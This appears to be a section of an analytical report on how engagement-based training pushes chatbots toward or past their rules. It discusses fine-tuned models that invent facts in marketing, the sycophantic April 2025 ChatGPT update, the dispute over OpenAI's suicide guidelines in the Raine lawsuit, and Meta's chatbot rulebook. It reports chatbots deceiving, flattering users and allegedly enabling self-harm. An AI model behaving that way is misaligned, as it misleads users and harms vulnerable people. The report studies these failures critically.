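Nine of the ten rates rose, but most of the changes are small. El and Zou's abstract reports a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to roughly three extra pitches in 1,024. The abstract also pairs that 14 percent rise with a 6.3 percent gain in sales, but the two figures come from different runs. The sales gain came from the simpler training method, under which deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 percent.

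The scoring was crude. GPT-4o answered one question about each message, and "disinformation" meant any number or quantitative claim missing from the source. That would include even a correct statistic if it wasn't in the source, but not an invented quotation without numbers. El and Zou checked 100 examples by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, except on unsafe encouragement, where it missed four of the ten messages they judged harmful.

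A repeat of the experiment defined the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. Populism rose again, by 19 percent on average, and so did misrepresentation, by 18 percent. Disinformation in the election task didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The evidence is therefore stronger for increases in exaggerated marketing and populist language than for an increase in invented facts.

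El and Zou also compared trained models only with untrained ones, not with models fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive while gaining almost no sales, so fine-tuning itself may account for part of the increase in deception. With real people, they tested only whether the gain in sales carried over, and it did. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 56.2 percent of 925 choices, but El and Zou did not test whether the false claims caused that preference.

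Inventing a product feature is a breach under the test used for the cases below, because the prompt forbade it. Most messages obeyed the prompt both before and after training. But the training had no penalty for disobeying it, and according to the constrained-maximum argument, breaches should occur when the penalty is too weak.

### What people prefer and how it changes their judgment

Simulated audiences may not share human tastes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,405 human participants in the United States. In two experiments, people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the Reddit users. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers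 had made either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

Endorsement made people feel more in the right, by 2.07 and 1.55 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.03 points in the live conversations. It also made them less willing to apologize or make amends, by 1.34, 1.04 and 0.49 points respectively. Neither a warmer style nor telling people that the reply came from a human significantly changed these effects.

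People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted their source more and were more willing to use it again. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), covers two of the three experiments. In both, the sycophantic replies were rated about 9 percent higher in quality, or roughly half a point. A company that trained a model on ratings like these would reward it for endorsing users. Anderson and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as credit assignment, because training can't easily trace a damaged friendship back to the reply that contributed to it.

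Cheng and colleagues also asked 11 models for advice and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In disputes where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. These results fit the idea that training on approval produces sycophancy, but they don't show that training caused the models' behavior.

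Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy drives engagement, but their experiments measured what people said they would do after one exchange, which is weaker evidence than whether they actually returned. Irvine and colleagues measured actual returns but not sycophancy. Each of Cheng's experiments also compared two kinds of advice, so part of the difference in how people judged themselves may come from criticism making them less confident.

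An average preference can also hide disagreement among users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Some users found the praise irritating and tested the chatbot by proposing bad business ideas to see whether it would object. Others, often people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, sought affirmation. The researchers found these posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so they can't estimate how common either group is. But if both groups are large, a model trained on approval would get the most approval by telling them apart, as the therapy chatbot did with its simulated users.

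### The dispute over measuring sycophancy

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, object that some tests of "social" sycophancy penalize good manners by counting validation, indirect wording and a positive tone as warning signs. These are also features of what psychologists call conversational receptiveness, which is language that shows a willingness to engage with another view, such as acknowledging it or softening one's claims. A person can be receptive and still disagree, for instance by telling a friend that her anger was understandable but that she was wrong to walk out.

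To test whether receptive wording raises sycophancy scores, Isley and colleagues took Reddit comments that told a poster they were in the wrong and had a model rewrite them to be more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 percent of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher for sycophancy. Across human and AI replies that found the poster in the wrong, receptiveness and sycophancy scores correlated at 0.64. The receptiveness score is also imperfect, since it correlates with people's ratings at only 0.48.

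They then showed 200 people the original and rewritten replies side by side. Participants rated the rewritten human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. For replies originally written by a chatbot, the improvement was only 0.13 points, probably because those were already fairly polite. The overall pattern was the same among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong.

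The objection is strong against tests that score tone and weaker against Cheng and colleagues' figures, which count replies that explicitly endorse what the user did. Tone may still explain some of the preference they found, but endorsement raised rated quality by about half a point, several times the 0.13 points that Isley and colleagues got by improving the tone of chatbot replies. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different materials, but it suggests that people like being told they are right as well as being spoken to kindly.

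Isley and colleagues also found that simply telling models to be more receptive could make them more deferential. But when they first anchored a model to its own independent judgment, it became more receptive without deferring more often. A company could use this method to gain some approval without its chatbot coming close to breaking a rule against flattery.

### The missing test of where a rule is set

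None of the experiments described here varies the position of a written rule and measures how close the trained model comes to it. El and Zou used a fixed instruction. Williams and colleagues came closest to varying a rule with the filter that scored harm from 1 to 5, but they set its limit at 2 and didn't compare other limits.

Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on the same engagement reward, with the filter's limit set at 2, 3 or 4, and then scoring the harm in each copy's replies. The results would show that the model was at the edge of its rules if harm rose with the limit, or well inside them if harm stayed at the same level below 2 in every copy. The scoring method would need to separate endorsement from politeness, because otherwise a model that had only become more polite would appear to have moved closer to the limit.

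## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI trained a version of ChatGPT partly on real users' approval, released it, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI published its own account on May 2. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published that November, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

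### Training and testing

The update changed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. According to OpenAI, this update combined changes to how feedback was used, to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and to how recent its data was. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

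OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It didn't explain what that signal was or how much weight each signal had, but a hypothetical example shows how changes that seem harmless separately can cause sycophancy together. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one. If the thumbs data adds 0.6 points to the flattering reply and another change adds 0.5, the candid reply still scores higher under either change alone. Under both, the flattering reply scores 0.1 points higher, so training makes flattery more likely.

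OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' preferences before the April 2025 update. The Wall Street Journal described this earlier training in a December 2025 article, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Millions of times a day, OpenAI showed ChatGPT users two replies, asked which they preferred, and trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this method improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did much better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

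For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The results of these offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was working on a sycophancy test. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

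OpenAI then ran an A/B test on the remaining versions, and one that staff came to call HH was the clear winner. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to HH daily.

Before the release, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team recalled that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Despite its testers' impressions, OpenAI released HH, which had good test results, because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

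### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which someone told ChatGPT that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful". When another user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea "has potential".

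OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. Staff who investigated the cause concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, also attributes the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

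### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and the Times agree on the order of events, the favorable A/B test, the testers' unease and the role of user feedback. OpenAI gives more detail about the training, and the Times gives more about who objected and which measures mattered to managers.

The accounts differ on how clearly the testers warned the company. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. If managers heard a specific warning about flattery, they knowingly accepted the risk to get better usage figures. If they heard only that the model felt odd, the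 failure had more to do with poor tests.

The accounts also differ on the version that OpenAI restored, a March update called GG. OpenAI described GG's behavior as more balanced. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that those updates included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

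GG's flaws also make it hard to measure the harm HH did. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but HH was available for only a few days, so those cases can't show how much HH added to problems users may already have had with other versions.

### Why this was a breach

On April 11, two weeks before the release, OpenAI (2025) published a version of its Model Spec with a section titled "Don't be sycophantic". Under this rule, the assistant should help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". When someone asks for a critique, it should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

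The rule sets no numerical limit on praise, but its examples are strict. A friendly reply about a haiku violates it by not mentioning that the poem departs from the usual syllable pattern. Encouraging someone who feels like a god is much further from what the rule allows. Whether the reply about the cafe breaks the rule is less clear, since "has potential" could be part of an honest critique.

OpenAI described the updated model as "noticeably more sycophantic" and acknowledged that the Model Spec "explicitly discourages" this behavior. It didn't publish the share of replies that broke the rule, but its description and its decision to withdraw the model suggest a regular pattern rather than a few bad replies.

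OpenAI could cite ChatGPT's system prompt as a defense, because the April spec gave OpenAI's system messages more authority than the rule against sycophancy, which developers and users could also override with explicit instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt, including an instruction to "match the user's vibe". But matching someone's tone doesn't require praising their bad ideas. OpenAI also warned in the spec that its models did not yet fully follow it, which makes a breach less surprising but doesn't make the behavior permissible.

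HH wasn't at the edge of the rule either, because no release test kept its behavior just inside the limit, and the new training had weakened the reward signal that discouraged flattery. This resembles the earlier example in which a weak penalty lets a product go past its limit. OpenAI responded by changing the model and promising better tests of whether its models follow the spec, rather than by loosening the rule to fit its product.

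### How training and the launch decision combined

Both routes contributed to the release. Training on approval made the model flattering, as one would expect from the experiments with simulated users, and managers then chose that version because users liked it. Neither account suggests that anyone asked engineers to make ChatGPT flatter people.

By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure of success for the product team. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT and oversaw the update, had worked at Dropbox and Instacart. He told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track use by the hour, day, week and month. This was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research than about whether people used it.

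The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' reactions. The test counted thumbs-up clicks, preferences between replies and usage. If users approve of flattery in training, they will probably approve of it in the test too, so the good result was little evidence that HH served people well. The Model Behavior team's concerns were more independent evidence because they came from reading the replies, but managers gave them less weight than the test result.

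This doesn't prove that HH would have kept people coming back. Nolan quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who compared the update to New Coke, a 1985 recipe that many customers rejected even though it did well in taste tests. She guessed that flattery wins when people compare two replies but becomes irritating when it is everywhere. The higher daily return rate in the A/B test is some evidence against her guess, but the test was short, and the people who complained online may not have been typical users. Neither account gives usage figures for the days when everyone had HH, so it's unclear whether the backlash reduced engagement or only damaged OpenAI's reputation.

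### New release tests and the reaction to GPT-5

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to announce even subtle updates. It also said problems with a model's behavior could now block a release, even if A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgment. Under that policy, Model Behavior's concerns would have been enough to stop HH. But the policy works only if managers are willing to delay a release. In December 2025, according to the Journal, executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2, although the article doesn't connect that dispute with sycophancy.

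GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was a larger change. The company called it "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, and it was more willing to challenge delusional ideas. Many users found it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Altman made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. By mid-October, he was saying OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company was letting users choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

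OpenAI declared an internal "code orange" over sycophancy in the spring of 2025. In October, Turley declared another, this time over growth, citing "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley thought the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

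If Turley was right, OpenAI lost some engagement by moving away from flattery, which would mean that a slightly warmer or more agreeable GPT-5 would have had higher engagement. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and OpenAI faced stronger competition by then. Google had released a popular image generator, and its Gemini app had briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, despite protests from users who were attached to it. By then, the company had few such users to lose. Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the model every day. Some of them objected to safeguards in GPT-5.2 that discouraged the kind of relationship they had with the older model.

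### The plan to allow erotica

OpenAI had dealt with sexual chatbots before. One of its early customers was Replika, an app that let people create AI friends, and many users had sexual conversations with these friends. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". Some employees had worried that users would become dependent on chatbots, while others had argued that adults should be free to do as they wished.

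In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. He presented this as treating adult users like adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). He defended the plan when people criticized it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December 2025, then in early 2026, and shelved it in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes several problems. Models trained on data that included sexual content also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. The system that estimated users' ages was wrong about one time in ten. OpenAI's advisers warned that the feature could encourage unhealthy emotional attachment, and some investors saw "relatively small upside"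 given the risk to the company's reputation.

OpenAI said it wanted to study the long-term effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). In September 2026, the feature still had no release date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, as Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported.

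OpenAI announced that it would change a limit but didn't do so. The announcement came in the same month as the Code Orange over growth, but the timing alone doesn't show that the goal was engagement. Commercial pressure eventually worked against the plan too, because investors thought the likely gain was too small to justify the risk. In the earlier example, a large enough loss of trust likewise made it unprofitable to go as far as a rule allowed.

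### Whether OpenAI aims for engagement

OpenAI denies that it tries to keep people in ChatGPT for as long as possible. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it wrote that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product often means it worked. It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it regards this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. A spokesperson gave the Times a similar explanation and called the goal "healthy engagement".

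Some of OpenAI's actions support this. It withdrew HH despite the strong A/B result, made GPT-5 less agreeable, and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it added the reminders only months after its safety researchers had suggested them, following reports of severe effects on some users. The researchers made the suggestion after a joint study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That correlation doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at the company considered the study too small and poorly designed.

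Other evidence shows that OpenAI cared a great deal about how many people used ChatGPT. Dashboards showed how much GPT-4o contributed to daily active users, and managers promoted the figures at staff meetings. One person who had worked on the model told the Journal that training on user signals had produced a "wow" bump in daily use. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. The company had also set a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, which it missed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

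None of these targets required flattery. A faster or more reliable chatbot could also attract more users, and Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's product work, wanted both improvements. The targets are also consistent with OpenAI's denial, which is about how long people stay, not how often they return. But HH did well on return rates, so a company that ignores time spent, as OpenAI says it does, could still choose a chatbot that flatters people.

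## OpenAI's changing rules on conversations about suicide

A California family accuses OpenAI of loosening its rules on conversations about suicide to increase engagement. When an update made ChatGPT too flattering in April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI kept its rule and changed the model. Adam Raine, who was 16, had talked to ChatGPT about his distress for months before he died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before that update. His parents sued OpenAI that August and added the accusation about the rules in October. OpenAI has published the rules, so anyone can check whether the company loosened them.

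### The refusal rule of 2022

The lawsuit's account begins with OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines for training ChatGPT. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, quotes the instruction "Provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that.'" The family's lawyers read this as a ban on any conversation about self-harm. But according to Fortune (2023), the guidelines called for a refusal when a user requested "inappropriate content", such as material that promotes hate or glorifies violence. On that narrower reading, ChatGPT had to refuse to write material promoting suicide, but the rule didn't clearly cover someone who only wanted to talk about feeling suicidal.

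OpenAI's practice may also have changed well before its published rules did. *Helping people when they need it most* says that OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and to respond with supportive, empathic language. If so, ChatGPT stopped giving flat refusals more than a year before the change the lawsuit describes.

### The versions of May 2024 and February 2025

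OpenAI published its first Model Spec on May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. One of its rules, which neither users nor developers could override, was that "the assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm". As an example, OpenAI showed ChatGPT refusing a request for suicide methods. In conversations about mental health, ChatGPT was also supposed to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and give them crisis resources where relevant, but this was a default that users and developers could override.

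On February 12, 2025, OpenAI replaced this draft with a longer version that kept both instructions but changed their wording and position.

| Provision | May 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging or enabling self-harm | Banned; users and developers can't override | Banned; users and developers can't override |
| Heading above the ban | "Don't provide information hazards" | "Take extra care in risky situations" |
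| Imminent danger | Covered only by a sample reply | ChatGPT must always advise seeking immediate help |
| Leaving the conversation | "Should not change or quit" it | "Should never change or quit" it |
| Outside support | Encourage users to seek it, and give crisis resources when applicable | When appropriate, "gently encourage" users to consider it "and/or" give crisis resources |

In the February version, OpenAI strengthened the ban by requiring ChatGPT to tell people that they are not alone and that others can help. It also told ChatGPT not to normalize harmful behavior. But OpenAI weakened its general advice on outside support and added an instruction to help users "explore what they are experiencing," which encouraged longer conversations.

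In both versions, OpenAI's examples of bad replies to a suicidal user included one that changed the subject. Another did no more than say that ChatGPT wasn't a therapist, recommend finding one and give the number of a crisis line. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to acknowledge the person's feelings before giving the number.

### Where the lawyers' account departs from the text

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's court filing, quotes the May 2024 instruction to let users "feel heard and understood" but leaves out the rest of the sentence, which is about seeking support and providing crisis resources. It also claims that engagement became "the primary directive". *News Alert* (2025), a press summary by the family's lawyers, calls the ban on encouraging self-harm a "secondary directive". OpenAI's text ranks the ban above staying in the conversation, because the ban was a rule and staying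 was only a default.

The complaint also alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its category of "disallowed content". The May 2024 version had no such category, and OpenAI had placed the self-harm ban under information hazards, next to a ban on helping people make weapons of mass destruction. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that draft, recommended separating the two bans because they need different treatment. The February version separated them and added the first list of disallowed content. The lawyers are right that the list didn't mention self-harm by name, but it did bar detailed steps for activities that could harm people.

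The ban remained in full, as Ostrovsky reported, and applied whether or not the danger was imminent. *News Alert* wrongly claims that OpenAI "downgraded" it to an instruction to try to prevent imminent harm, so that ChatGPT could discuss methods as long as death wasn't immediate. That instruction was a separate rule, which OpenAI illustrated with hazards such as a gas leak and unstable scaffolding.

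These corrections narrow the lawyers' point. If the 2022 guidelines did require ChatGPT to refuse all conversation about self-harm, OpenAI had reversed that rule by May 2024. In February 2025, it made the instruction to stay in the conversation more emphatic.

### Later versions

OpenAI published another version on October 27, 2025, five days after the family filed the amended complaint. According to *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* in Becker's Behavioral Health, the update clarified that models should avoid affirming delusions, respond with empathy to signs of distress, and encourage users to turn to professionals and people they know. OpenAI also changed its general description of how to handle harmful instructions, some of which had required "refusal or extra caution" in the February version and now required "refusal or safe completion", which means helping only as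 far as is safe.

The company later added principles for users under 18, after the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists suicide, self-harm and "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior" among the sensitive subjects. A revision in August 2026 clarified what kinds of relationship are appropriate between a chatbot and a teenager, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

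The version of OpenAI's Model Spec now in force dates from October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes two of the spec's five values that bear on suicide. Minimizing harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes following relevant professional norms. In a conversation about suicide, those norms presumably include the ones crisis counselors follow.

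Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged this version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. The order of authority is essentially the same. But he objected that OpenAI now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm when explaining the purpose of its highest-level rules, although that change doesn't by itself loosen any rule.

### What the family has to prove

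Adam Raine's family alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI loosened its rules to increase engagement and that the change contributed to his death. In October 2025, the family changed its accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. Ostrovsky reports that the family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

The lawyers rely heavily on timing and competition to explain OpenAI's motive. The complaint alleges that OpenAI came to see refusals as interruptions that weakened users' sense of connection and shortened their time on the platform. Jay Edelson, one of the lawyers, told Ostrovsky that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for a week instead of months to launch before Google's Gemini. Shorter testing might explain why the company missed problems, but not why it would change its rules on suicide.

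The timing is also weaker evidence of a link to the GPT-4o launch than it looks. OpenAI called the May 2024 spec a first draft and wrote in it that "we have not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", so it can't simply have been a new set of instructions for GPT-4o, which launched five days later. Parts of the spec came from documents that OpenAI had already used in training, so the instruction to stay in the conversation may already have been in use. An earlier date would weaken the link to the launch, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI acted out of concern for users.

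The lawyers cite Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT as evidence that the February 2025 change contributed to his death. *News Alert* reports that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January, 1.6 percent of them containing self-harm language, to 300 a day in April, 17 percent of them containing it. The share containing such language rose about tenfold, which the complaint describes as a tenfold increase in messages containing it. The number of those messages rose much more, because he was also using ChatGPT more.

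These figures show that his condition was getting worse while his use was growing. They can't show that the February change caused either, because a person in a deepening crisis might have used ChatGPT more under the old rules too, and because OpenAI's training lags behind its published rules. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with him by January, before the February change. The May 2024 change could still have contributed, since he began using ChatGPT regularly that September.

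The complaint's most serious allegations are that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see how much danger he was in, and offered to draft a suicide note. If the quoted conversations are accurate and representative, ChatGPT broke both the 2024 and the 2025 versions of the rules. Neither version allowed a chatbot to enable self-harm, however long it stayed in the conversation.

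In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. The company said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts before using it, and that he had broken its terms of use. The complaint and the answer are the two sides' accounts, not court findings. Even if ChatGPT urged him to seek help that often, it could have broken the ban in other replies.

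### The case for staying in the conversation

There is a good reason, unrelated to engagement, to drop a refusal rule. Someone who admits to feeling suicidal and receives "I can't answer that" may feel rejected and be less willing to tell anyone else. The US National Institute of Mental Health advises people helping someone who may be suicidal to ask directly about suicide, listen, and help them connect with support. The May 2024 default is close to that advice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* similarly argues that ChatGPT can offer a "supportive space" and guide people toward friends, family or a professional.

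But that advice is for people, and a friend who listens can also stay in the room, call a relative or go with the person to a hospital. The February 2025 spec limited what ChatGPT could do in an emergency. In an example about a stranger outside a user's home, OpenAI labeled ChatGPT contacting the police itself as "overstepping". If a chatbot can't act outside the conversation or bring anyone else into it, it has to rely on the user to act on its suggestions. The benefits of listening therefore support an instruction not to abandon someone suddenly, but they don't show that a chatbot should keep talking for months.

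OpenAI's instruction to recommend outside help is weak evidence against the engagement motive. A company that only wanted longer conversations would have little reason to send people elsewhere, but a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and still keep the user talking. In February 2025, OpenAI weakened its wording on outside support, which fits the family's theory slightly better, though OpenAI may have only wanted ChatGPT to sound less mechanical.

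### From a flat rule to a judgment

Edelson called the instructions contradictory because ChatGPT had to continue the conversation without encouraging self-harm. Crisis counselors do both every day, so the instructions can be followed, but doing so requires judging where sympathy ends and encouragement begins. In February 2025, OpenAI recommended telling a distressed user that "it's completely understandable to feel overwhelmed". The complaint alleges that ChatGPT treated suicidal thoughts themselves as understandable. A model trained partly on users' approval might well learn to ignore this difference, as the therapy chatbot did when Williams and colleagues trained it on simulated users' ratings.

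A refusal rule is easier to check, because a reader can see whether the chatbot refused. It also gives the chatbot fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose each reply in a conversation about suicide has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking the ban, independently of the others. Over 1,000 replies, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. In practice, the risk per reply may rise as a conversation gets longer. *News Alert* notes that, on the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" over many exchanges.

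If the instruction to stay in the conversation contributed to harm, this is the most plausible way it did so, and it could have happened even if no one at OpenAI wanted more engagement. It also suggests remedies other than returning to refusals, such as training ChatGPT to consider what a user wrote earlier. OpenAI has since worked with mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognize when an ordinary-looking request follows signs of distress, refuse it, and guide the person toward support.

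Better training can reduce breaches without a stricter ban. OpenAI compared the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, both released before it changed the spec that October. The score rose from 0.805 to 0.890 on a test of whether the model withheld self-harm instructions, and from 0.273 to 0.926 on a new mental health test. OpenAI cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Even so, the scores suggest that how well a model follows its rules can matter as much as small changes in their wording.

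The public evidence doesn't establish whether OpenAI's 2022 guidelines forbade supportive conversations about suicide. If they did, OpenAI later changed that rule. It did not change its rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm. A company acting out of care and one seeking more use could both have written the instruction to stay in the conversation, so its wording can't show the motive, but internal records might. If OpenAI's staff consulted clinicians and compared how people fared after refusals and after supportive replies, that would favor the company's explanation. The family's explanation would be much stronger if managers had compared the two kinds of response by how often people came back.

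## Meta's internal rulebook for chatbots

The public record shows some of how Meta set its rules for chatbots, but not why OpenAI changed its instructions on suicide. In August 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal rulebook that Meta's staff and contractors used to build and train chatbots. In January 2026, a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general made public messages in which Meta employees argued about what the company's chatbots should be allowed to do with teenagers.

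### What counted as acceptable

The rulebook is more than 200 pages long and covers the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Horwitz's two articles, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, describe the rulebook's sample prompts, with answers that Meta labeled acceptable or unacceptable, sometimes with a reason. According to the rulebook, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic.

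According to the rulebook, acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz said an acceptable answer might be a little unfortunate, but Meta wouldn't adjust the model because of it.

A rulebook like this separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones but doesn't rank the acceptable ones. In the training that Nie and colleagues describe, annotators ranked replies by choosing the more engaging of two. Suppose a chatbot could give a lonely user four replies with engagement scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the rulebook forbids only the one that scores 8. Training on engagement then favors the reply that scores 6, even if the people who wrote the rulebook would have preferred the one that scores 2. It's unclear whether the annotators used this rulebook, but both documents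 concern chatbots on the same apps.

### How fine distinctions set the limits

The table combines Horwitz's reporting with details from Jackson (2025), in *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*.

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Role play with a minor | Romantic or "sensual" conversation | Describing sexual acts |
| A child's appearance | Calling the child attractive | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
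| Groups of people | Demeaning them for a protected characteristic, such as race | Dehumanizing them for it |
| False claims about a real person | Making them with a statement that they are untrue | Making them without one |
| Health | False information about a treatment | Definitive advice, in phrases such as "I recommend" |

The limit on describing children as desirable applied only below the age of 13, which was also the minimum age for using Meta's AI products. The rulebook's strictest wording on appearance therefore covered only children too young to be allowed to use the chatbots, and gave less protection to the teenagers who were allowed. The ban on describing sexual acts had no such cutoff. But a romantic role play develops over many replies, and a chatbot that may continue one until it becomes sexual has to recognize that point every time. Ordinary variation would carry some conversations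 past the limit, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that averages exactly the permitted amount of flirtation.

Meta prohibited hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people. The rules allowed a chatbot to write, on request, a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could not compare Black people to animals, which Meta considered dehumanizing. This distinction depends mostly on vocabulary. A reader could find the permitted paragraph more persuasive than a crude insult, because it looks like an argument.

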